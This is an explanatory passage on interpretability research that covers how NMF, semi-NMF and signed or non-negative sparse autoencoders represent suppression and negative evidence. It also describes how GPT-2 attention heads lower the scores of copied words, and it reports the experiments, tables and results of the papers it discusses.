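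NMF then factorizes the table of activations into 25 concepts. CRAFT illustrates each concept with the crops that contain the most of it. For the class "chain saw", the concepts seemed to include the engine, the blade, a person's head, jeans and a tree trunk. For a new picture, CRAFT keeps the concepts fixed and finds the non-negative amounts of each that best rebuild the picture's activations. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the most of it and factorizes their activations in an earlier layer, which splits the concept into narrower ones.

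A concept that makes sense to people may still not matter to the network. CRAFT therefore multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and passes them through the rest of the network. The importance of a concept is its total Sobol index:

importance_i = (average variance of the output when only amount i varies) / (variance when all amounts vary)

The average is over the random values of the other amounts, so the index includes the concept's interactions with them.

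Finally, CRAFT draws a heatmap for each concept. It calculates how small changes in the activations would change the amount of the concept, then traces this back to the pixels with an ordinary attribution method. When a network misclassified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, the two most influential concepts were dirt and the ski trousers people wear to clear snow. The heatmaps showed where each appeared in the photograph.

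Fel and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict a network's answers. In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures, each with the network's answer and an explanation, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures shown without explanations. The score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 is an improvement. Each version of CRAFT or ACE, an older method that clusters pieces of pictures, had between 22 and 32 participants per task.

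| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best ordinary heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

On huskies and wolves, people with CRAFT were right 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 56% to 66% without explanations. On leaves, CRAFT had only a tiny advantage over ordinary heatmaps. On foxes, people with CRAFT did worse than people without explanations, and no method beat having no explanation.

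None of the tasks required people to understand evidence against an answer. With only two classes, someone who has learned which features make the network answer "wolf" can predict "husky" whenever those features are missing. A good score therefore doesn't show that the explanations contain all the negative evidence the network uses.

In another experiment, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people looked for the odd one out among five crops, where the other four shared a concept. The experts succeeded 70% of the time and the others 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. With the narrower concepts from an earlier layer, these rates rose to 75% and 67%, though the experts' improvement was not statistically significant.

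### Where the minus sign disappears

A ReLU can remove some negative information before NMF is applied. In the example of the setter's snout (s) and the spaniel's (p), a unit that computes ReLU(s − p) outputs 0 for a spaniel alone and for a photograph without dogs, so NMF cannot distinguish the two from this unit's output.

The factorization can also hide a subtraction that has left a trace in the data. Suppose the layer has three units: s, p and t = ReLU(s − p). On the photograph of the setter alone their activations are (2, 0, 2), and on the photograph with both dogs they are (2, 1.5, 0.5). If negative numbers were allowed, the natural parts would be

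setter = (1, 0, 1)

spaniel = (0, 1, −1)

and the second photograph would be 2 × setter + 1.5 × spaniel. The −1 records that a spaniel lowers t. NMF can't use it, but it can rebuild both photographs exactly with a different pair:

setter alone = (1, 0, 1)

setter with spaniel = (1, 1, 0)

The photograph with both dogs is now 0.5 of the first part and 1.5 of the second. Adding the spaniel reduces "setter alone" from 2 to 0.5, so the suppression looks like one part replacing another.

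Sobol importance then removes the sign of a concept's effect on the answer. Suppose NMF has found the setter's and spaniel's snouts as separate concepts, in amounts s = 2 and p = 1.5, and the score is y = s − p. The random factors vary s between 0 and 2 and p between 0 and 1.5. Variance grows with the square of the range, so the importance of the setter's snout is 2² / (2² + 1.5²) = 0.64, and that of the spaniel's is 0.36. The score s + p would give the same importances. On the photograph of the setter alone, the spaniel's amount is zero and stays zero when multiplied by a random factor, so its importance is zero, even though a spaniel would have lowered the score.

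A suppressing concept may be missing from the list, because CRAFT factorizes only pictures that the network assigned to the class being explained. Spaniel snouts will be rare in pictures that the network classified as "setter", partly because they lower the setter score. Including pictures of other classes in the factorization would make them easier to find.

### Recovering the sign from the class weights

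In many convolutional networks, the class scores are a weighted sum of the last layer's averaged channels. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, use this to give each concept a weight towards a class. If W_kj is how active channel j is in concept k, and c_j is the channel's weight towards the class, the concept's weight is

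Σ_j W_kj × c_j

The score is then the sum of each concept's average amount times its weight, plus a bias and whatever the factorization failed to rebuild.

NMF keeps the entries W_kj from being negative, but the last layer's class weights c_j can be negative, so a concept's weight can be too. For y = s − p, the class weights are 1 and −1, so the concept (1, 0) gets a weight of 1 and (0, 1) gets −1. On the photograph with both dogs, the explanation can list +2 for the setter's snout and −1.5 for the spaniel's, which add up to the score of 0.5.

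This works only if the subtraction happens after the layer that NMF factorizes. Suppose the class score is t from the three-unit example. The concept "setter alone" gets a weight of 1 and "setter with spaniel" gets 0. The score of 0.5 is still correct, but neither weight is negative, whereas the signed parts would have weights of 1 and −1. Because the weights don't show the suppression, a researcher would have to factorize an earlier layer or look at how t is computed to find it.

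If several layers lie between the concepts and the score, the weights are harder to calculate, but a researcher can change the amount of a concept and see whether the score rises or falls. For y = s − p, adding the spaniel concept to the activations from the photograph that shows only the setter lowers the score. This tests for an encoded absence without pasting anything over the photograph, though the altered activations may not correspond to any real picture.

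### Do people understand additive parts better?

*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) describes a trade-off between PCA and NMF. PCA gives the smallest possible squared error for a given number of components, but its components contain positive and negative numbers that cancel. NMF avoids this cancelling but is somewhat less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues replaced a network's activations with versions rebuilt from 5 to 50 concepts and measured how well this preserved the network's predictions. PCA did best, and NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew. Clustering, which assigns each activation pattern to a single concept, did worst.

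They then asked 157 people to match a highlighted region in a picture with one of five concepts, each illustrated by example pictures. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Network and pictures | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA each time, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the concepts. On the first network, people using PCA reported 78% confidence, about the same as those using NMF, but were right only half as often.

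The test wasn't entirely fair to PCA, because Zhang and colleagues illustrated each concept with the pictures that scored highest on it, which show only one end of a contrast. For the contrast (1, −1), people would have seen snouts without tails but not tails without snouts. Some of PCA's disadvantage may therefore come from the choice of pictures rather than from negative numbers. Participants also saw only the five concepts with the highest weights towards the class, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can understand a concept that counts against the class.

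Later work mostly supports NMF as a good compromise for image classifiers. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) compared the same three kinds of method on three networks and placed NMF between PCA and clustering. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still describes NMF's concepts as particularly interpretable, despite their poorer reconstruction.

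### Layers with negative activations

Plain NMF only adds and multiplies non-negative numbers, so it can't reconstruct a layer's negative activations. This rules out many transformer layers, including most of those in language models.

One workaround is to add a constant large enough to make every number positive. But zero then no longer means that a neuron is inactive, and if no zeros remain, the factorization is no longer unique, as with the snouts and tails. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that such preprocessing may distort the structure of the activations. Another workaround is to split each neuron into two columns, one for positive values and one for the size of negative values. A sentiment of −2 would become (0, 2). This keeps all the information, but NMF treats the two columns as separate features, even though praise and hostility are opposite ends of one axis.

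The more common solution is semi-NMF, a variant from 2010 that keeps the amounts non-negative but allows negative numbers in the parts. It could use the natural parts from the three-unit example, (1, 0, 1) for the setter and (0, 1, −1) for the spaniel. A concept can include a reduction in some neurons' activations, but an input still can't contain a negative amount of a concept, so praise and hostility would need two separate concepts.

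Donoho and Stodden point out that when parts can contain negative numbers, requiring non-negative amounts never determines the parts uniquely, because a wider set of parts can always rebuild the same data. Users of semi-NMF therefore often add a preference for sparse solutions, in which most numbers are zero.

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) used semi-NMF to factorize activations inside three language models' MLP layers, which process each word fragment separately. They kept only the largest positive and negative numbers in each part, and compared the results with sparse autoencoders, which also rebuild activations from a few features.

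To check whether a feature detects a concept, another language model described the feature from the text that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that expressed the concept and five that didn't. More than three-quarters of the semi-NMF features responded more strongly to the sentences that expressed the concept. Semi-NMF did about as well as large public sparse autoencoders, and better than ones trained on the same data with the same number of features.

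The researchers also amplified each feature while the model continued the words "I think that". A language model then judged whether the text expressed the feature's concept and read fluently. Semi-NMF scored higher than the sparse autoencoders at every layer tested. The researchers tried each feature with both signs and kept the better result, to be fair to features that might suppress their concept, but we can't tell from the score how many did.

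Their experiment on the days of the week shows suppression. In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Tuesday's own neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lowered the other days by 2.2 to 3.3, so these neurons worked mainly by suppressing the alternatives. The other days' neurons also raised their own day and lowered most of the rest, although Thursday's raised "Wednesday" by 0.6. This suppression is visible only in the logits, so a list of the text that activates Tuesday's neurons wouldn't reveal it.

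Semi-NMF may be hard to scale up. Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 features. *DUNE* (2026), which used semi-NMF as a baseline, had to fit it on a sample of 400,000 word fragments because the whole table of amounts has to fit in the processor's memory. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that semi-NMF can compete with sparse autoencoders in small tests, but that large-scale comparisons are still scarce.

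Non-negativity may also be less effective at producing parts when the data include negative values. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) compared several methods on vectors that two AI models compute from satellite data for every 10-metre square of land. With the same number of active features, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the vectors better than PCA and NMF. On one model's vectors, the sparse autoencoders' features changed mainly over distances of 20 to 33 km, compared with 200 to 270 km for components from PCA and NMF, so the autoencoders' features were closer to local parts of a landscape.

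The comparison isn't quite even, since NMF had only 64 components, as many as the vectors have numbers, while the sparse autoencoders had 1,024 features. But a sparse autoencoder with random parts that stayed fixed during training also had features at a scale of about 23 km. Apparently, the features were local because only a few could be active at once, and forbidding subtraction had little effect.

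## Should sparse autoencoders allow negative activations?

Most sparse autoencoders (SAEs) limit how many features can be active at once and forbid negative activations. Only the first constraint is needed for sparsity. Some researchers have therefore built SAEs with signed activations, so one unit can represent two opposite things, such as praise and hostility. These versions can waste fewer units, and increasing or decreasing a signed unit's activation has roughly opposite effects on a model's output. But a unit's positive and negative sides usually aren't related in any way a reader could name, and a negative value rarely means a concept is missing.

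### From sparse coding to ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK

SAEs are a modern form of sparse coding, which describes each input as a sum of a few parts from a large set. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding to break photographs of natural scenes into parts. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers found that such parts matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well.

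For each input x, sparse coding looks for a table of parts D and a list of amounts z that minimize

½ × Σ(x − Dz)² + λ × Σ|z_i|

where λ is the price of using a part. The price depends on the size of an amount but not on its sign, so amounts can be negative. If a part is a light bar above a dark one, an amount of −1 gives a dark bar above a light one.

Classical algorithms search for the best amounts separately for every input, which is too slow for modern language models. An SAE calculates them in one pass by multiplying the model's activations by a table of learned weights, adding a bias, and applying an activation function. The results are the activations of the SAE's units, called latents. Each latent has a direction in the model's activation space, and the SAE rebuilds the model's activations by adding up these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation.

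The activation function is what removes the negative amounts. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derived the three common activation functions from sparse coding. They took a standard algorithm for finding the amounts and ran only its first step, starting from zero. This step compares the input with each part, which gives a provisional amount u. It then replaces u with the value of z that minimizes

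½ × (z − u)² + penalty, where z ≥ 0

The form of the penalty determines the activation function:

- If the penalty is λ × z, the best z is u − λ, or zero if u is below λ. This is a ReLU with a shifted threshold.

- If the penalty is a fixed charge of λ for any z other than zero, keeping u costs λ and dropping it costs ½u². Keeping it is worthwhile when u is at least √(2λ). This function is called JumpReLU, because its output jumps from zero to u at the threshold.

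- If there is no charge but only k amounts can differ from zero, the best choice is to keep the k largest. This function is called TopK.

Each of these has a two-sided version without the condition z ≥ 0. For example, suppose the provisional amounts are 3, 0.5 and −2, with λ = 0.5 and k = 2:

| Penalty | With z ≥ 0 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| λ per unit | 2.5, 0, 0 (ReLU) | 2.5, 0, −1.5 |
| Fixed charge of λ | 3, 0, 0 (JumpReLU) | 3, 0, −2 |
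| At most k amounts | 3, 0.5, 0 (TopK) | 3, 0, −2 (AbsTopK) |

TopK keeps the 0.5 and drops the −2. If the parts have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, this adds 4 to the squared error. AbsTopK, the version Zhu and colleagues propose, drops the 0.5 instead, which adds only 0.25.

The 3 in the first row also shrinks to 2.5, which is a problem unrelated to signs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that SAEs trained with such a penalty systematically underestimate how strongly features are present.

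All three penalties produce zeros with or without the condition z ≥ 0, so researchers who keep the condition need a reason other than sparsity. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an SAE to find differences in performance between language models, applies a ReLU because the SAE's features should be additive, which is also the appeal of non-negative matrix factorization.

### Two latents for one axis

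Like semi-NMF, a non-negative SAE needs separate features for praise and hostility, one latent with direction d and another with direction −d. Researchers call this problem sign splitting. A signed latent can represent both praise and hostility.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many such pairs. They studied latents that are active on more than 10% of word fragments, mainly in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. A latent has two sets of weights, one for detecting its feature and one for rebuilding the model's activations. For each latent, they looked for a partner whose weights point the opposite way in both sets. They scored each pair by multiplying the similarities for the two sets, so exact opposites score 1 (−1 × −1). Most latents active on more than 30% of word fragments scored above 0.9.

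These pairs reflect something in the language model. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the frequently active latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE, almost no frequently active latents appeared. But the split into two latents comes from the ban on negative values. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) warns more generally that the output of such tools reflects their built-in assumptions as well as the network's behaviour.

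The score rose strongly with how often a latent was active, so rarely active latents are less likely to have an opposite. Since most latents are rarely active, sign splitting probably wastes much less than half of an SAE's latents.

The two ends of an axis may not have fixed meanings. One pair of latents seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, but healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one latent or the other and asked an AI judge which latent the resulting text fit better. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when it had examples from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when it had examples from other texts. They suggest that the model uses such directions to mark whichever topic is active, although they could not rule out a general meaning that is hard to describe.

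### Keeping the largest values of either sign

Zhu and colleagues trained SAEs with JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK on the language models GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. With the same number of active latents, AbsTopK usually reconstructed the models' activations more accurately than the other two. One would expect this because each signed latent provides two directions and all the SAEs had the same number of latents.

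One AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in pairs of sentences that differed only in that word. An ordinary SAE would need two latents to represent this contrast.

The researchers also tested whether the latents are useful for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by changing its internal activations. They tried to make two models safer and measured the result with HarmBench, which tests how models handle harmful requests. They used MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to check whether steering damaged the models' other abilities. Higher scores are better on both tests. The methods they compared included difference-in-means, an older method that subtracts the average activation on examples without a concept from the average on examples with it.

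| Model and layer | Test | No steering | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| | HarmBench | 17.0 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| | HarmBench | 17.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | MMLU | 52.2 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
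| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| | HarmBench | 19.0 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |

AbsTopK did better than TopK on both tests every time, but by at most 3.1 points, while steering of any kind raised the HarmBench scores by about 50 points or more. AbsTopK roughly matched difference-in-means, which is a good result because difference-in-means needs labelled examples for each concept. Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. They also steered the models only towards safety, so the experiment doesn't show whether pushing the same latents the other way would have the opposite effect.

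They also ran six standard tests of SAE quality on two layers of each model. AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons and tied in one. It always scored best on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether an SAE separates concepts that tend to occur together. In one version of this test, researchers train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it confuses profession with gender. They then set the latents for gender to zero and measure how much better the classifier identifies professions. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK scored 0.35 and TopK scored 0.26. A score of 1 would match a classifier trained directly on the right concept.

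### A replication with mixed results

Later experiments didn't consistently confirm these advantages. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) compared TopK and AbsTopK on the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. Both kinds of autoencoder had 4,096 latents, with 40 active at a time, and were otherwise trained the same way.

| Measure | TopK | AbsTopK |
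|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, artificial data | 0.447 | 0.318 |
| Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| Reconstruction error, DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| Spurious correlation removal, Pythia-160M | 0.381 | 0.330 |
| Similarity of directions between runs, Pythia-160M | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| Overlap of active latents between runs, Pythia-160M | 0.398 | 0.631 |

AbsTopK did much better than TopK on artificial data, but Nelson and colleagues had built those data from parts with positive and negative amounts. On both real models, AbsTopK's reconstructions were slightly worse than TopK's. Nelson and colleagues think their results may differ from Zhu and colleagues' because the two teams trained their SAEs differently.

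They also suggest that the score on spurious correlation removal may be lower because the test removes a concept by setting latents to zero, and zero more clearly means "absence" in TopK. This can't be the whole explanation, since AbsTopK scored best on the same test in every comparison by Zhu and colleagues.

The last two rows of the table show another advantage of allowing negative values: AbsTopK's results agreed more from one run to the next. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often find different latents, which makes it hard to trust either set. One likely reason for AbsTopK's better agreement is that a non-negative SAE may contain both d and −d, and sparse coding has trouble determining activations uniquely when directions differ only in sign.

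### Half as many latents

In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) tested whether signed SAEs can work with fewer latents. They started from the gated SAE, a non-negative design that calculates separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. The penalty for using latents applies only to the first calculation, so it doesn't shrink the activations. Their version adds a dead zone around zero. A latent is positive if its gate value is above the zone, negative if it is below, and zero if it is inside.

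Simple counting shows how many latents this could save. If a fraction p of the features form opposite pairs, each pair needs one latent instead of two, so the number of latents falls from H to

H × (1 − p/2)

If 20% of 10,000 features were in pairs, 9,000 signed latents would be enough, because one signed latent can represent both features in a pair. Each signed latent has three extra parameters, but its direction alone takes 2,048 parameters in the models that Wieciech and colleagues studied. The signed design therefore needs fewer parameters overall once about 0.3% of features are in pairs.

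The first experiment used artificial data with 128 axes, each with a positive and a negative end. A signed SAE with 128 latents had a reconstruction error of 0.00996, the same as that of a non-negative SAE with 256 latents. A non-negative SAE with 128 latents had an error of 0.01298 and almost completely failed to represent the negative ends.

The real data came from the middle layers of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. In each model, the researchers studied the output of an MLP layer, the output of an attention layer (which moves information between word fragments) and the residual stream (the running total that all layers add to). They compared a signed SAE that had 16,384 latents to non-negative SAEs that had 32,768 and 16,384. R² is the share of variation in the model's activations that an SAE reproduces, and dead latents are those that never activate. The table shows the signed SAE's figures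 minus those of each non-negative SAE, with about 64 latents active at a time.

| Activations | R², versus 32,768 | Dead latents, versus 32,768 | R², versus 16,384 | Dead latents, versus 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.016 | −73.5 points | +0.017 | −47.6 points |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | −34.9 points | −0.008 | −26.2 points |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | −54.3 points | +0.0001 | −1.9 points |
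| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.022 | −82.0 points | +0.013 | −51.8 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.007 | −62.2 points | −0.006 | −56.8 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −41.3 points | −0.002 | +10.2 points |

The signed SAE matched a non-negative SAE twice its size and had far fewer dead latents. At every sparsity level the researchers could compare, its R² was never more than 0.025 lower than the larger SAE's.

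But the R² values of the two non-negative SAEs in the table differ by at most 0.009, so halving the number of latents made little difference even without negative values. On Pythia's MLP output, 74% of the larger non-negative SAE's latents were dead, which left about 8,600 in use, compared with about 16,350 in the signed SAE. These results therefore don't show that the signed SAE saved space by merging opposite pairs.

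The comparison at equal size is better evidence about the effect of allowing negative activations. In that comparison, they raised R² by 0.017 and 0.013 on the two MLP outputs, and made little difference or lowered R² slightly elsewhere.

Negative values alone don't guarantee a better reconstruction. On Pythia's MLP output, with 32,768 latents, R² was 0.741 for the new signed SAE, 0.711 for the non-negative gated SAE and 0.666 for AbsTopK. AbsTopK had no dead latents there, so avoiding dead latents isn't enough for a good reconstruction. The signed gated design can be unstable. With 32,768 latents on SmolLM3's residual stream, its R² fell as low as −4.3, far worse than always predicting the average. Resetting the thresholds of dead latents prevented the collapse.

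### The two sides of a latent rarely have opposite meanings

A signed latent can also combine two features that have nothing to do with each other, which costs some accuracy. Suppose the features have directions of length 1, never occur together, and have a cosine of c between them, where c is zero or negative. The best single direction for a signed latent then loses a share of

(1 + c) / 2

of their squared length. For exact opposites, c = −1 and nothing is lost. For the wheels and whiskers that shared two neurons with windows, at angles of 120 degrees, c = −0.5 and the loss is 25%. If the directions are at right angles, the loss is 50%. An SAE with few latents may still accept such a loss, and would then have a latent that is positive for wheels and negative for whiskers.

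After submitting their paper, Wieciech and colleagues added an audit of how often the two sides of a latent have opposite meanings. They sampled 150 signed latents that were active on both sides. For each side, they collected 12 short texts and highlighted the word fragment in each where the latent was active. Two AI judges received the two sets without labels, described each set, and then classified the relation between them.

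The judges found a clear opposition in only 2 of the 135 cases where they reached a consensus, or 1.5%. One latent was positive for concrete, countable nouns and negative for abstract plurals, or the other way round. The rate for random pairings of sides from different latents was 0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The judges considered the two sides unrelated in 64% of cases, and in 65% of the random pairings.

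The results were similar for other designs. The judges called the two sides unrelated for 59% of AbsTopK latents and for 63% of pairs of roughly opposite latents in the non-negative gated SAE. Most of the opposite pairs in this audit therefore don't seem to be the two ends of a meaningful axis. This weakens the main argument for negative values, which is Zhu and colleagues' concern that ordinary SAEs split such axes in two.

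The latent for "man" and "woman" is compatible with this result. Zhu and colleagues started with a contrast that people understand and found a latent that represents it, whereas the audit sampled latents without regard to their meaning. Some signed latents represent opposites that people can recognize, but a randomly chosen one is unlikely to.

The audit has several weaknesses. The judges agreed only moderately (κ = 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When Wieciech and colleagues split the examples for one side of a latent into two sets, the judges recognized a relation in only 9 of 12 cases. Both judges could at least partly interpret both sides of just 36% of the signed latents, so some of the missing oppositions may be due to latents that are hard to interpret at all. The audit also covered only one middle layer in each of two fairly small models. Still, the judges' mistakes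 would also have affected the random pairings, and the signed latents did no better than those.

The researchers think the result makes sense in hindsight. Training rewards an SAE for rebuilding activations with few latents, so the SAE pairs features that fit well on one line, whether or not people would describe them as opposites.

### Pushing one latent both ways

The two sides can still have opposite effects on the model. Wieciech and colleagues set a latent to a strongly positive value and then to a strongly negative one, leaving the rest of the model's activations at that point unchanged. Each time, they recorded how the log-probability of every possible next word fragment changed. Their score is the negative of the correlation between the two sets of changes, so it is 1 if the effects are exactly opposite and −1 if they are the same.

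| What the researchers pushed | Range of average scores |
|---|---|
| Latents of the signed gated SAE | 0.52 to 0.97 |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Pairs of roughly opposite non-negative latents | −0.71 to −0.38 |
| Random directions, with pushes of the same size | −0.49 to −0.35 |

For example, if increasing a signed latent makes "he" more likely and "she" less likely, decreasing it tends to do the reverse. By contrast, a push in a random direction disturbs the model in much the same way as a push in the opposite direction.

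The low scores for the pairs are surprising, because if two latents had exactly opposite directions, activating one and then the other would be the same as pushing a single latent up and then down. The scores suggest that these pairs were only roughly opposite, so the result may be weak evidence about the close pairs that Sun and colleagues found among frequently active latents.

The comparison also leaves out the simpler method of subtracting the direction of a single non-negative latent. Researchers already steer ordinary SAEs this way. For example, one of the standard tests that Zhu and colleagues used sets latents to negative values to suppress dangerous knowledge of biology. A non-negative SAE never produces negative values itself, but a researcher can set them by hand. A fair test of whether signed SAEs give better control would include this method.

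The steering results and the audit don't conflict, because a direction can have reliable opposite effects on thousands of word fragments without either side matching a concept that people have a name for. Someone can measure those effects to steer with a signed latent, but to explain a decision with it, they have to work out the meaning of each side separately.

### What negative values and zeros can mean

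The sign of a latent is partly a matter of convention. If an SAE reverses both a latent's direction and the sign of its activation, their product stays the same, because (−2) × (−d) = 2d. Nelson and colleagues therefore ignore such reversals when they compare two signed SAEs. "Man" might be positive in one training run and negative in the next, so the sign of an activation doesn't show whether a feature is present or absent. In a non-negative SAE, by contrast, a latent's activation can only show that its feature is present.

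A negative activation is usually a response to something in the input, which may be opposite evidence, such as hostility in a film review, or an unrelated feature that shares the latent. If a latent is positive for wheels and negative for whiskers, a value of −0.9 indicates whiskers. The picture could still contain a wheel, such as a cat on a bicycle, but the wheel would make the value less negative than whiskers alone would.

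An activation could indicate an absence in at least one situation. Suppose a model represents "this text is in English" with a strength of 1 on 90% of word fragments and 0 on the rest. SAEs commonly subtract a learned bias from the model's activations before they compute the latents. If the bias contains 1 unit of "English", what remains is 0 on English text and −1 on the rest. The latent then needs to be active on only 10% of word fragments instead of 90%, which makes the code sparser. But a non-negative SAE could be equally sparse by using a latent that points the opposite way and has an activation of +1. In both designs, an absence can look like an ordinary active feature, and a researcher would have to test whether adding English moves the activation toward 0.

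Zeros are ambiguous in both designs too. Suppose a model represents praise and hostility on a single axis:

| Text | Non-negative praise latent | Non-negative hostility latent | Signed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rave review | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Harsh review | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Review with equal praise and hostility | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| List of screening times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The praise latent is zero for both the harsh review and the list of screening times, so a reader needs the hostility latent to tell them apart. A signed latent separates them by itself. But neither design distinguishes the mixed review from the list of screening times, because praise and hostility cancel out in the model's activations before the SAE receives those activations.

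The activation function is another source of zeros. A feature may be present but too weak to cross a threshold, or it may be the 41st strongest in an SAE that keeps only 40. A zero can therefore mean that a feature is absent, weak, cancelled out or ranked below the cutoff.

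## How do language models suppress answers?

Researchers often can't be sure what a sparse autoencoder's latent means, but they can directly measure whether a part of a language model raises or lowers the score of a particular next word. Some parts mostly lower scores. One lowers the scores of words the model was about to copy from earlier in the text, and others lower the scores of whole groups of words, such as years. A model can also decline to answer a question because declining is its default response and nothing has switched it off.

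A language model continues a text by giving a logit to every word fragment in its vocabulary. At each position in the text, the residual stream starts as a representation of the current word. Attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, add information from earlier positions. Neurons in the MLP layers read the stream at their own position and add a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by their activation. At the end, the model compares the stream with a direction for each word:

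logit of a word = word's direction · (first contribution + second contribution + …)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. Each contribution therefore has its own share of the logit, which is negative if the contribution points away from the word's direction. If the shares for "love" are +4, +1 and −2, its logit is 3. (Models also rescale the stream before this step, which multiplies all the shares by the same factor.)

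Researchers can apply the same step to the unfinished stream at an earlier layer. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

### A head that lowers the right name

A standard task for studying these contributions is to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers usually report the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so a positive difference means the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

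In GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, three attention heads do most of the final copying of "Mary" to the output. Other heads consistently lower the model's score for "Mary". This is puzzling, because training should discourage heads that make the right answer less likely.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains one of these heads, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10). The head makes a word less likely when earlier parts of the model have predicted it by copying it from the text. In the sentence about the store, the copied name is right, so the head makes the prediction worse. But copied words are often wrong in ordinary text, and overall the head improves the model's predictions.

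The researchers illustrate copy suppression with the phrase "All's fair in love and war". After "All's fair in love and", it works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the text.
2. L10H7 responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love", which means that it takes information from that position.
3. The head adds a contribution to the stream that lowers the logit of "love".

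An attention head can make "war" more likely by lowering the logit of "love", without raising the logit of "war". Suppose the logits are 3 for "love" and 2 for "war", and ignore all other words. The probability of "war" is 0.27. If the head subtracts 2 from the logit of "love", the probability of "war" rises to 0.73. An attribution method that explains the logit of "war" would give the head a score of zero, although the head changed the answer from "love" to "war".

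In one example from web text, the head makes the model less likely to predict "Adobe" after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess". The actual next word is "passwords". In another, it makes "cocaine" less likely after a phrase about stopping "cocaine and", where the actual next word is "alcohol".

### How much of the head's behaviour is copy suppression?

McDougall and colleagues first used the head's weights to calculate its output if it attended to a single word. For 84.7% of the roughly 50,000 words in the vocabulary, the attended word was among the ten that the head suppressed most, which would almost never happen by chance. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a word, that word was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

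The researchers also calculated that, for 95.7% of the vocabulary, a prediction of a word made the head attend to that word more than to any other. The head seems to respond to predictions in particular, because the match was much weaker when they replaced the prediction with the model's representation of the word as an input. This comparison matters because GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to read words and to predict them, so the head might otherwise have been matching similar representations.

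Finally, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly, and of that output only the part that lowered the word in question. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

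1 − (average divergence when only copy suppression remains) / (average divergence when the head's whole direct effect is gone)

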